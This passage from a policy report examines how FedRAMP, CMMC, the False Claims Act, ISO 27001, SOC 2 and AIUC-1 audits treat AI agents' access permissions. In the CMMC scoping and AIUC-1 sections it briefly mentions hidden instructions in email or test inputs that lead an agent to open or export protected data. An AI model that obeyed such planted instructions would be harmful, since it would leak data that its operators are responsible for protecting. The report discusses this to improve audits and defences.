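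- **Changes to the product:** The final text does not clearly prevent an agency from asking the provider to build narrower permissions. The provider could point to the heading, or to another rule that tells agencies to let certified services follow FedRAMP's rules. The agency could point to the text, and to the statute, which lets it add requirements where necessary.

An agency also cannot insist on Rev5 or 20x without a similar finding of need. The JIT indicator, which expressly covers non-user accounts, is part of 20x, so an agency that insists on 20x for that reason has to justify the choice. The rule mentions the type of certification and the path to it but not the class, so an agency can apparently insist on Class C, which requires least privilege on either route.

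The agency can still refuse to authorize the service, so a provider that declines to supply important evidence may lose the sale. The more likely obstacle is habit, because staff who see the heading may conclude that they cannot ask. Having to get a senior official's signature will also discourage some of those who understand the rule.

### The fast track and the certified AI products

FedRAMP began to give some AI services priority on 18 August 2025, and GSA (2025) announced the change a week later. The fast track was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions:

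- the service had features for large organizations, including single sign-on and role-based access control
- the provider guaranteed to keep customer data separate, so that nothing a model learned from it would leave the customer's environment without permission
- at least five large agencies wanted the service, or the government's council of chief information officers recommended it
- agencies could buy it through the GSA's Multiple Award Schedule
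- the provider could meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The second condition limits vendor access. Role-based access control limits what each employee can do in the service, so it may indirectly limit an agent working under that employee's account. No condition covers an agent's own permissions, which is understandable because FedRAMP designed the scheme around chatbots.

ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September 2025, with Low-level certification planned by early November. FedRAMP then opened a Moderate-level pilot to a small group that included services on the fast track, and granted the first pilot authorizations on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). OpenAI announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had reached 20x Moderate, now called Class C.

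Perplexity was the first AI company to complete the full 20x process at Class C, rather than the pilot (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). FedRAMP announced the certification on 2 November. The Marketplace has labelled pilot certifications separately since October, so buyers can tell the two kinds apart.

Agencies can also use AI models through larger clouds that have their own certification. A guide from the vendor Precision Federal lists Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's government cloud and Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, both at FedRAMP High, the nearest equivalent of Class D. According to the guide, coverage on Vertex AI depends on the region and model. Certification would not override an order like the one directing agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

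A certified edition may offer fewer functions than the commercial one. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version supported only "Chat mode" and searched stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. Customers who wanted OpenAI's command-line coding tool had to install a specific version with a settings file they could not change. These restrictions probably limit an agent more than any of the identity indicators do. OpenAI intends to remove many of them as it brings the two editions closer together.

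### Criticism of FedRAMP's reviews

In March 2026, ProPublica reported that FedRAMP, under its old process, had authorized Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of cloud services for sensitive government data, although FedRAMP's reviewers had been unable to examine most of the service.

The Justice Department adopted Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. After three years, 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. Waterman restarted the review after he became FedRAMP's director in 2024. The new team reviewed two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the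 system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024 despite the deficiencies described in its cover report. The team explained in its summary that refusal would affect several agencies already using the service.

ProPublica also raised doubts about the assessors. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft had hired, privately admitted to the government that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. If that is accurate, the firms were unwilling to disclose the problem in a report for the client who paid them.

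The companies and the GSA dispute much of this. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, acknowledged that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for drawing them. The GSA said that paying an assessor does not inherently create a conflict of interest if the assessor meets professional standards.

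Microsoft also replied publicly on the day of the report, in *Built on Trust* by Lorimer (2026), a company vice president. Lorimer called the reporting flawed and wrote that agencies, assessors and FedRAMP had conducted a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He added that long exchanges are normal for a system of this size, and that FedRAMP commonly authorizes services with a plan to resolve the remaining problems.

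Lorimer is right that authorization with conditions is common. But the post does not address the team's finding that it lacked confidence in its assessment. That finding is the strongest evidence in ProPublica's account because it came from FedRAMP's own staff. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had never received that feedback.

The case also shows how a review can miss a problem with vendor access. The Justice Department barred non-US citizens from maintaining its systems without a waiver. The department learned from an earlier ProPublica investigation that Microsoft was using engineers based in China, including on GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice on government systems.

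The 20x route answers part of this criticism. Providers could respond to a request for diagrams with a vague paper, but that is harder to do with continuous automated tests. A provider also cannot stay on the market through an agency sponsor while it takes five years to supply the test results. However, the provider still pays the assessor and now has more say over the scope. FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget when ProPublica published its report.

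FedRAMP's view of its job has also changed. M-24-15 called for an expert programme that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. This division of work is reasonable if agencies have staff who can assess the evidence, but ProPublica found that they often do not. An agency without such staff may treat "Class C" as a safety rating, which FedRAMP says it is not.

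FedRAMP could face the same problem with popular AI services as it did with GCC High. The fast track favours products that at least five large agencies already want, and an agency that has built its claims process around an AI agent will not easily give it up. If a later assessment finds that the provider's staff or software can reach too much data, FedRAMP will again have to weigh that finding against the disruption that withdrawing the service would cause.

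## Defence contracts and penalties for false security claims

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, buys goods and services from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of aircraft parts, on their own computers, which FedRAMP does not certify. The department sets security requirements for those computers through its contracts. In 2020 it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet them. A contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

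CMMC has an advantage over FedRAMP for limiting AI agents because it assesses the company that uses a cloud service, including the permissions that company gives an agent, while FedRAMP assesses the service's supplier. Since July 2026, however, the defence department has required only self-assessments from contractors.

### The three levels and least privilege

CMMC mostly checks requirements that contractors already had. The level depends on how sensitive the information in a contract is, as GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, explains:

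| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Assessor under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is non-public information produced or supplied under a contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
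| 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | The same 110 and 24 more | A government assessment centre, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

Level 1 limits access to authorized users and the software acting for them, but it does not include least privilege. Level 2 does, because its 110 requirements come from NIST's SP 800-171, a shorter relative of the SP 800-53 catalogue. Four of them matter most for an AI agent:

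- **3.1.1** limits access to authorized users, devices and processes acting on behalf of users.
- **3.1.2** limits users to the types of transactions and functions they have permission to carry out.
- **3.1.3** requires the company to control where controlled information flows.
- **3.1.5** requires least privilege, including for security functions and privileged accounts.

NIST's procedure for assessing the least-privilege requirement is narrower than the requirement's wording suggests. The assessor checks whether the company has identified its privileged accounts and security functions, and whether it authorizes access to them according to least privilege. An agent with an ordinary account that can read every drawing in the company might pass. An assessor would have a better case under 3.1.2 if the company had written down what the agent may do, because the assessor could then compare that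 with the agent's actual permissions.

A company that fails CMMC's least privilege requirement (3.1.5) cannot get even a conditional Level 2 status. That status gives a company 180 days to finish some of the work, but the company may generally postpone only requirements worth one point, and least privilege is worth three.

### The phases and the July 2026 suspension

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The plan would add outside assessments for Level 2 in the second year and Level 3 assessments in the third, after which CMMC would cover all applicable contracts.

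On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, four months before it was due to start. The department says CMMC is now "paused in Phase 1 and may only require self-assessments". Contractors therefore no longer have to let an outside assessor check them, though the government will still carry out some assessments of its own. The 110 requirements remain in force, as does DFARS 252.204-7012, the contract clause that requires contractors to protect controlled information.

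The department gave a reform task force 60 days to review the programme. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department does not appear to have set a new date for Phase 2.

Few companies had a certificate when the suspension came. *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2*, from the certification organization NSF, reported 431 Level 2 certificates as of late October 2025. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* reported 896 final and 36 conditional certificates by February 2026. In August, The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, counted about 2,000 certified contractors.

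*CMMC Level 2 Assessment Bottleneck* (2026), by the compliance vendor Infonaligy, uses the final rule's estimate that 76,598 organizations would eventually need a certificate. A vendor's press release on Business Wire gives 118,000. About 2.6% of these companies had certificates by August if the lower estimate is right, or 1.7% if the higher one is. During the suspension, the department cannot demand a certificate from any company in this group.

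Even without the suspension, there might not have been enough assessors. The Cyber AB had approved about 110 firms by August, and each would need to complete about 230 assessments a year to cover 76,598 organizations every three years. GAO warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials intended to rely on waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

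Self-assessment avoids the queue, but its record is poor. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the required protections, so the department began CMMC. Contractors' self-assessed scores reached a record high in 2026, yet contractors doubted their accuracy, as Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. The Cyber AB found that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the government's later inspection. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a weakness to their managers may appear to be reporting their own failure.

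Some contractors are still pursuing CMMC certification despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

### Cost and small suppliers

The Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase 2 mainly because of its cost. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, and government research suggested that Phase 2 would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The estimated cost of compliance for small businesses was over $7 billion.

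Cost estimates for a single company differ widely. In 2021 the department expected an assessment to cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration estimates that outside certification costs a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The estimates may differ partly because they include different amounts of preparation. The Cyber AB's largest burdens in meeting the 110 requirements included an outside security provider, a practice assessment, and licences for Microsoft's GCC High, the cloud service whose FedRAMP review ProPublica criticized.

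The department first responded to the complaints by simplifying CMMC, introducing it in phases and offering free help. By July 2025, 21,535 companies were participating in its Project Spectrum, which provides training and advice. In 2026 the department accepted much of the criticism, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that CMMC was hitting smaller businesses "inappropriately hard" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). A request for comments drew over 1,100 replies, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause.

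Davies denied that the department had become less concerned about security. She argued that an assessment shows only whether a company complied on one day, and said the department wants continuous checks instead. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but does little to keep a factory's production equipment running during an attack. Universities want changes too. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, called for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts.

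The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of CMMC's assessment firms are small businesses, and that they had to meet the same 110 requirements to win approval. It has an interest in keeping outside assessments, but its argument weakens the cost objection. Contractors have had to meet these requirements since 2016, so much of the expense that critics attribute to CMMC comes from doing what contracts already required. The objection is stronger against the price of the assessment itself, especially for a company with only one small defence contract. Davies's preference for continuous checks is sensible, but the department has suspended the outside assessments before putting such checks in place.

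### When an AI agent reads controlled information

SP 800-171 and the CMMC rule do not set separate requirements for AI agents, so a contractor has to apply their general requirements. Suppose a 60-person company makes brackets for a military aircraft. Its AI agent reads controlled drawings, looks up earlier orders, drafts quotations and e-mails suppliers. The agent runs on the company's own server but sends its prompts to a commercial language model.

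| Part of the system | Does it come into scope? | What an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Server that runs the agent | Yes, because it processes the drawings | Evidence for the relevant Level 2 requirements |
| Agent's account | Yes, because the agent acts on behalf of users | The responsible person, a list of permissions and logs |
| Search and quotation tools | Yes, if controlled information passes through them | The functions each tool allows |
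| Search index and saved prompts | Yes, if they contain information from the drawings | Who can read them and how the company protects them |
| E-mail tool | Yes, if it can send controlled information | Limits on recipients and attachments |
| Outside model service | Yes, if controlled information reaches it | FedRAMP Moderate status or evidence of equivalent security |

If the agent uses an engineer's login, the company can still identify an authorized user, but it has the shared-login problem that NIST describes. With a separate account, the company could limit the agent to the drawings for the current quotation. An assessor has grounds under SP 800-171 to ask why the company has not done this, though the narrow procedure for 3.1.5 makes a failure harder to record.

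Under the defence clause, a cloud service that stores, processes or transmits controlled information for a contractor must meet FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or provide equivalent security. This requirement would apply to an AI model service that receives a controlled drawing in a prompt. An employee who pastes such a drawing into an ordinary commercial chatbot could therefore put the company in breach, even if the chatbot's developer also sells a FedRAMP-certified edition.

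Contractors may find it hard to tell whether a service qualifies. The Cyber AB complains that the differences between FedRAMP's older certifications and 20x "significantly confuse the matter". If the service has no valid FedRAMP status, the contractor has to examine extensive evidence that its security is equivalent. A company could avoid this by running an open model on its own server, but it would then be responsible for securing that server under the 110 requirements.

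The rule could become looser. The department asked contractors how it could give more credit for the commercial security products they already use, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The Cyber AB suggested accepting some cloud services without FedRAMP status if they have strong private credentials, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a suitably scoped SOC 2 report. Contractors could then use more AI services, but how well the drawings are protected would depend on what those private audits cover.

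CMMC's scoping rules can let an AI agent escape close inspection if it falls into the category for equipment that could handle controlled information but that company policy keeps away from it. Assessors usually review the documents for such equipment and make only a limited check if the documents raise questions. A company might place an office agent in this category because its policy forbids the agent to open drawings. If the agent's account can still open them, a hidden instruction in an email may be enough to make it do so. Assessors should ask whether a technical limit supports the policy.

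A certificate also applies to a system, not to the whole company, as Elevate Consult explains. The bracket maker could hold a valid certificate for its engineering network and run the agent on an office network that no assessor has examined. The Cyber AB warns that adding a cloud service after an assessment can alter the boundary that the assessor examined, and a new tool for an agent could do the same. The company must update its security plan and affirm its compliance every year, but three years may pass before the next full assessment.

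### The AI security framework that Congress ordered

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such systems, and extends to components such as source code and model weights.

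The section requires the framework to cover risks including insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems and data. Protection should be stronger where theft or tampering would do more damage to national security. Congress also told the department to build on NIST's publications and the department's existing programmes, including CMMC. It provided for the department to add the resulting requirements to contracts through its acquisition rules.

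The section mainly concerns who or what can reach the AI system. A rule against insider threats might stop an engineer from copying a model's weights, but it would not by itself stop the bracket maker's agent from opening every drawing. The list of risks does not require the department to limit agent permissions, but the department could still do so, because NIST's publications contain least-privilege controls and an agent with too much access can expose data.

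The department had until 16 June 2026 to update Congress on its progress. It does not appear to have published the framework by early December. The CMMC suspension makes the work harder, because Congress expected the framework to extend existing programmes and the department has not yet decided what CMMC will look like.

The department's security requirements differ in how much they depend on new legislation. The department based its 2016 security clause on existing powers, while section 1513 is a new statutory order about AI. CMMC falls between the two, because Congress required a cybersecurity framework for contractors in the defence authorization act for 2020 but left most of its design to the department. That discretion allowed the department to suspend Phase 2 through two memoranda, which Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) describes.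 Even when Congress orders a programme, then, outsiders may not check compliance by a certain date.

### How the False Claims Act punishes false statements

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to deal with fraud by Civil War suppliers, lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The contractor must have acted "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth but not honest mistakes. The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay.

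CMMC's yearly affirmations can help prosecutors prove such a case. Each is a dated statement that the company meets specified requirements, and the department makes the required CMMC status a condition of winning the contract. OMB applies similar reasoning in its memorandum on "unbiased AI", which directs agencies to label terms as material to payment.

Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These lawsuits are particularly important while contractors assess their own security, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a score is false.

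Three settlements that the Justice Department announced in 2025 show what can lead to a case:

- **MORSECORP** agreed in March to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with SP 800-171. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually minus 142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had served a subpoena. It had also used an outside e-mail host without making sure that the host met the FedRAMP Moderate requirements or their equivalent.
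- **Raytheon and Nightwing** agreed in May to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had used an internal system without the required protections or a security plan for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. A former engineering director who brought the case received about $1.5 million.
- **Aero Turbine** and its private-equity owner, Gallant Capital, agreed in July to pay $1.75 million. The government alleged that they had failed to implement required controls and had given an Egyptian software company files containing sensitive defence information, which its staff had no authorization to see.

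Of the three cases, Aero Turbine was the most directly about access control, though it concerned access by people at another company. None of the three concerned AI. Settlements may have slowed in 2026. In a podcast that year, the compliance vendor Summit 7 said it knew of no cybersecurity settlements with defence contractors so far in 2026 (*We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC*).

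The government would have a case similar to its allegation about MORSECORP's e-mail host if the bracket maker's managers knew that their agent was sending controlled drawings to a model service without FedRAMP Moderate status or equivalent security, and still affirmed full compliance. A case about the agent's permissions would be harder to prove. The company could argue that it honestly believed the agent needed access to every drawing, and SP 800-171 does not specify how narrow an agent's access must be. Written evidence, such as a warning from an employee or a privilege review that management ignored, could weaken that defence.

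The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has failed even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent. The Act also depends on somebody discovering the false statement, and it penalizes false statements rather than weak security. For example, a contractor that truthfully reports a low score may lose work, but it owes nothing under the Act.

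## ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits

The False Claims Act protects only the government. A hospital or bank that wants to check an AI supplier's security usually asks for an outside audit instead. These audits most commonly produce an ISO 27001 certificate, which companies use worldwide, or a SOC 2 report, which American buyers often prefer. Both can cover least privilege. But the company under audit writes most of the access rules itself, and the auditor mainly checks whether it follows them. A company can therefore pass even if its AI agent has far too much access, as long as its rules allow it.

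### How a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, which means the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organization manages its security. The current edition dates from 2022. The certificate applies to the management system and does not guarantee that any product is secure. A company usually gets one as follows:

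1. It defines the scope, such as "development and hosting of the customer support product".
2. It assesses its security risks and decides how to deal with each one.
3. It compares the measures it has chosen with the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A. In a document called the Statement of Applicability, it lists the controls it needs and explains why it has left out the others.
4. It runs the system, audits itself, and has senior managers review the results.
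5. An outside certification body reads the documents, then returns to check through interviews, records and samples whether staff follow them.
6. The certification body issues a certificate, normally for three years, and carries out a smaller audit each year.

Four of the Annex A controls matter most for access:

| Control | What it requires | What an auditor could ask about an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
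| 5.15, Access control | Access rules based on business and security needs | Do the rules cover accounts that software uses? |
| 5.18, Access rights | Granting, reviewing, changing and removing access according to those rules | Who approved the agent's access, and who last reviewed it? |
| 8.2, Privileged access rights | Restricting and managing privileged access | Does the agent have an administrator's rights? |
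| 8.3, Information access restriction | Restricting access to information in line with the company's policy | Does the system block what the policy forbids? |

None of the four controls requires a company to limit each account to the access its task needs. ISO 27002, the companion guidance, recommends restricting access to what people need to know, but auditors certify companies against ISO 27001. If a company's policy lets all "automation accounts" read every customer record, giving an AI agent that access complies with control 8.3.

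The auditor could still object to the company's risk assessment if it leaves out what a hijacked agent could leak, which is arguably a major risk. But the auditor would need to know enough about agents to raise this objection.

For a major nonconformity, such as having no access reviews at all, the certification body withholds the certificate until the company fixes the problem. For a minor one, it normally accepts a correction plan. A single agent with too many permissions would probably count as minor.

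### How a SOC 2 report works

A SOC 2 report is an attestation by an independent accountant, based on criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the company being examined can also include availability, confidentiality, privacy, and the accuracy of its processing.

The company describes its system and the controls it has designed to meet the criteria. The accountant then tests those controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, so it can show that the company had a sensible procedure for approving access on 1 June. A Type 2 report covers a period, often three to 12 months, and also tests whether staff followed the procedure throughout. Only a Type 2 report is much use to a buyer concerned about permissions that accumulate over time.

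Three of the criteria concern access to data and software. CC6.1 requires technical protection against unauthorized access. CC6.2 requires the company to authorize users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials when their authorization ends. CC6.3 requires it to manage access according to roles, responsibilities or the system's design, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". This wording is weaker than NIST's AC-6, because a company can consider least privilege and still grant broad access.

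In a SOC 2 report, the accountant lists each test and any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. If the exceptions are serious enough, the accountant qualifies the opinion to warn readers that the supplier did not meet part of the criteria. The supplier still receives a report, so a buyer who asks only whether it "has SOC 2" will not learn about the exceptions or the qualified opinion.

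Two other parts of a SOC 2 report matter for AI agents. One part lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, which often include setting their own users' permissions. If the list includes the agent's permissions, the accountant has not tested them. The other part names outside companies whose services the accountant excluded. A supplier that builds its agent on another company's language model can exclude the model's developer this way, and the buyer then needs a separate report from the developer.

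### How an auditor tests least privilege

In this invented example, a company sells customer support software. The system that holds its customers' records has 400 accounts, 12 of which belong to AI agents. One agent answers questions about late deliveries and needs to look up only one order at a time. Months ago, an engineer let it export the whole database to fix a failed task, and nobody withdrew the permission.

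An accountant preparing a Type 2 report for the year asks for a list of all 400 accounts and watches an administrator produce it, so that the company cannot quietly leave any out. A list from the personnel department would omit the AI agents.

The accountant picks 25 accounts at random from the list. For each one, the company must produce the original request, a manager's approval, and evidence that the permissions match the account's role. The accountant finds two employees who changed jobs but kept their old access for six weeks, and records both as exceptions.

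The company's policy also requires managers to review all access every quarter. The accountant selects two of the four reviews and checks that a manager signed each one and that administrators removed the access the manager rejected. Both reviews pass. The final report gives a clean opinion and lists the two exceptions, along with the company's promise to act faster when people change jobs.

The accountant never looked at the delivery agent, which is the likely result with a sample of this size:

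| Accounts the accountant examines | Chance of including the delivery agent |
|---|---|
| 25 of all 400 | 6.25% |
| A new sample of 25 each year for three years | About 18% |
| 5 of the 12 agent accounts | About 42% |
| All 12 agent accounts | 100% |

A random sample from the whole list would need 380 accounts to have a 95% chance of including this one account. Even if five agents had the same excessive permission, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 72% of the time.

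Sampling works much better for common failures. If 36 of the 400 accounts had the wrong permissions, a sample of 25 would include at least one of them about nine times in ten. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a company generally follows its procedures, but it is unlikely to find a single dangerous account, and one hijacked agent with an export permission can leak every customer's records. Auditors can reduce the problem with little extra work by treating agent accounts as a separate group and examining all of them, since most companies still have far fewer agents than employees.

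Even if the sample includes the agent, the accountant might not object to it. If the engineer filed a request for the export permission and a manager approved it, the paperwork would be in order. The quarterly review has a similar weakness. A manager who goes through 400 accounts in an afternoon may not know what a "delivery agent" does, and will probably leave its access alone to avoid breaking something.

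Software can check all 400 accounts for a particular fault, such as a non-user account that can export the database. This removes the sampling problem, but someone must first decide that no agent should have that permission.

Under both schemes, the company makes that decision itself. Federal agencies face the same difficulty under NIST's controls, but their assessors can compare an agent's permissions with the requirement for least privilege in AC-6. An ISO or SOC 2 auditor relies mostly on the company's own policy. The company also decides whether its agents are in scope. Neither scheme requires anyone to test how the model behaves within its permissions. If the delivery agent had only the access it needed but told customers that lost parcels had arrived, its access controls would still pass the audit.

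### ISO 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls

Standards bodies and companies have begun to write audit schemes for AI. The best known is ISO 42001, published in 2023, which applies ISO 27001's approach to AI management. A certified company must assess the effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, and keep to their intended uses. The standard also calls for logs of what AI systems do in operation, but it has no control that limits an agent to the tools its task needs. The cybersecurity executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO 42001 covers the management system, not the behaviour of agents. An auditor could therefore confirm that the delivery agent's intended use is well documented without checking its permission settings.

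The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a more technical framework called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas of security, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The matrix comes with materials for audits. It also maps its controls to ISO 42001 and the EU's AI Act, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

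Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which reproduces the list of controls from an earlier version, includes "Separation of Duties" as IAM-04, "Least Privilege" as IAM-05 and "User Access Review" as IAM-08. Open Security Architecture also matches NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, to 11 controls in the matrix, mostly in the identity and access group. A supplier that already has evidence for AC-6 could therefore reuse much of it. The overlap also suggests that the matrix relies more on ordinary access control than on new rules for agents.

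The strength of the evidence behind an entry in the alliance's public registry depends on the entry's level. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a supplier at the first level fills in a questionnaire about its own controls without any outside audit. The supplier can earn an extra badge by having software check its answers. The second level extends an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certification to the controls in the matrix. A buyer who knows only that a supplier is in the registry could mistake a questionnaire for an audit.

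### AIUC-1, an audit scheme for agents

AIUC-1 comes closest to a requirement for least privilege in AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a version of the requirements by an AI testing company, lists 49 controls. These are the most relevant ones:

| Control | Wording on agent permissions |
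|---|---|
| A003, Limit AI agent data collection | Restrict access "to task-relevant information only", based on user roles and context |
| B006, Prevent unauthorized AI agent actions | Restrict access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives" |
| D003, Restrict unsafe tool calls | Stop tool calls from "executing unauthorized actions", reaching restricted information or exceeding their intended scope |
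| D004, Third-party testing of tool calls | Have qualified outsiders test this behaviour "at least every three months" |

Under A003, an auditor could object to the delivery agent's export permission even though a manager had approved it, because answering a question about one parcel does not require the whole database. D004 adds a test of what the agent does, which an ordinary SOC 2 report does not include. If testers planted a hidden instruction to export the database and the agent obeyed, the company would learn about the fault without anyone having to pick the right account from a list.

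The requirements still leave the supplier considerable freedom. B006 measures an agent's access against its "declared objectives", and the supplier declares them. A company that describes its agent as a general assistant for all customer matters could justify much more access than one that describes it as a parcel-tracking tool. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a supplier decides which of its products count as agents and which one to certify. The supplier also has discretion over which tools and data flows the audit covers.

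OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, compared AIUC-1 with its own top ten risks for agents. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) identifies eight areas where the scheme may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity and the containment of agents while they run. Both are important for access control because an auditor may be unable to tell which agent exported a file unless each has a separate identity, and containment limits the damage when an agent does something its designers did not expect.

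According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team helps a supplier seeking the certificate fix any gaps, then tests its product against realistic attacks such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. An auditor accredited by AIUC then reviews the evidence. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, which also assesses cloud services for FedRAMP. After the audit, AIUC issues the certificate and can sell the supplier insurance.

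Zeltser considers these incentives the most important question about the scheme. The same company writes the requirements, helps suppliers meet them, runs the technical tests, and profits when more suppliers take part. Zeltser compares it with credit rating agencies, which inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they would have to pay for losses on agents they had wrongly certified.

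AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the founders' reply some support. It proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer risks its own money on the assessment. But AIUC has much less reason to be strict if most certified suppliers buy no insurance from it, or if the policy excludes the most expensive losses.

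In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that reviews of high-risk AI in finance end with a conclusion about the particular deployment, naming the system and the limits within which it operates. Buyers could usefully demand the same of AIUC-1 reports, since a certificate for "the agent" could remain valid after the agent's tools have changed several times.

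The scheme is gaining acceptance despite these doubts. The Cloud Security Alliance now lets companies display AIUC-1 certification in its registry, IT Brief Australia reported. On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

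Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because SOC 2 covers the supplier's staff and computers, while AIUC-1 covers the agent. The AICPA's involvement also gives AIUC-1 some outside authority, which it previously lacked. That involvement would do less to reduce the conflict of interest if AIUC continued to run the technical tests.

### Who pays the auditor

AIUC's conflict of interest is unusually broad, but companies also choose and pay their own auditors under ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Professional bodies try to limit this conflict. In the United States, states license accounting firms, and firms that issue SOC 2 reports generally have other accountants review their work every three years. National accreditation bodies inspect the firms that issue ISO certificates. But a company can also get an ISO 27001 certificate from a firm that no recognized body has accredited, and a buyer may not notice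 the difference.

The best experimental evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally hired its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of the readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and these plants also polluted less.

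The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A security audit also involves more judgement than a pollution reading, because no instrument can measure whether an agent has too much access, and this probably makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient.

### The allegations against Delve

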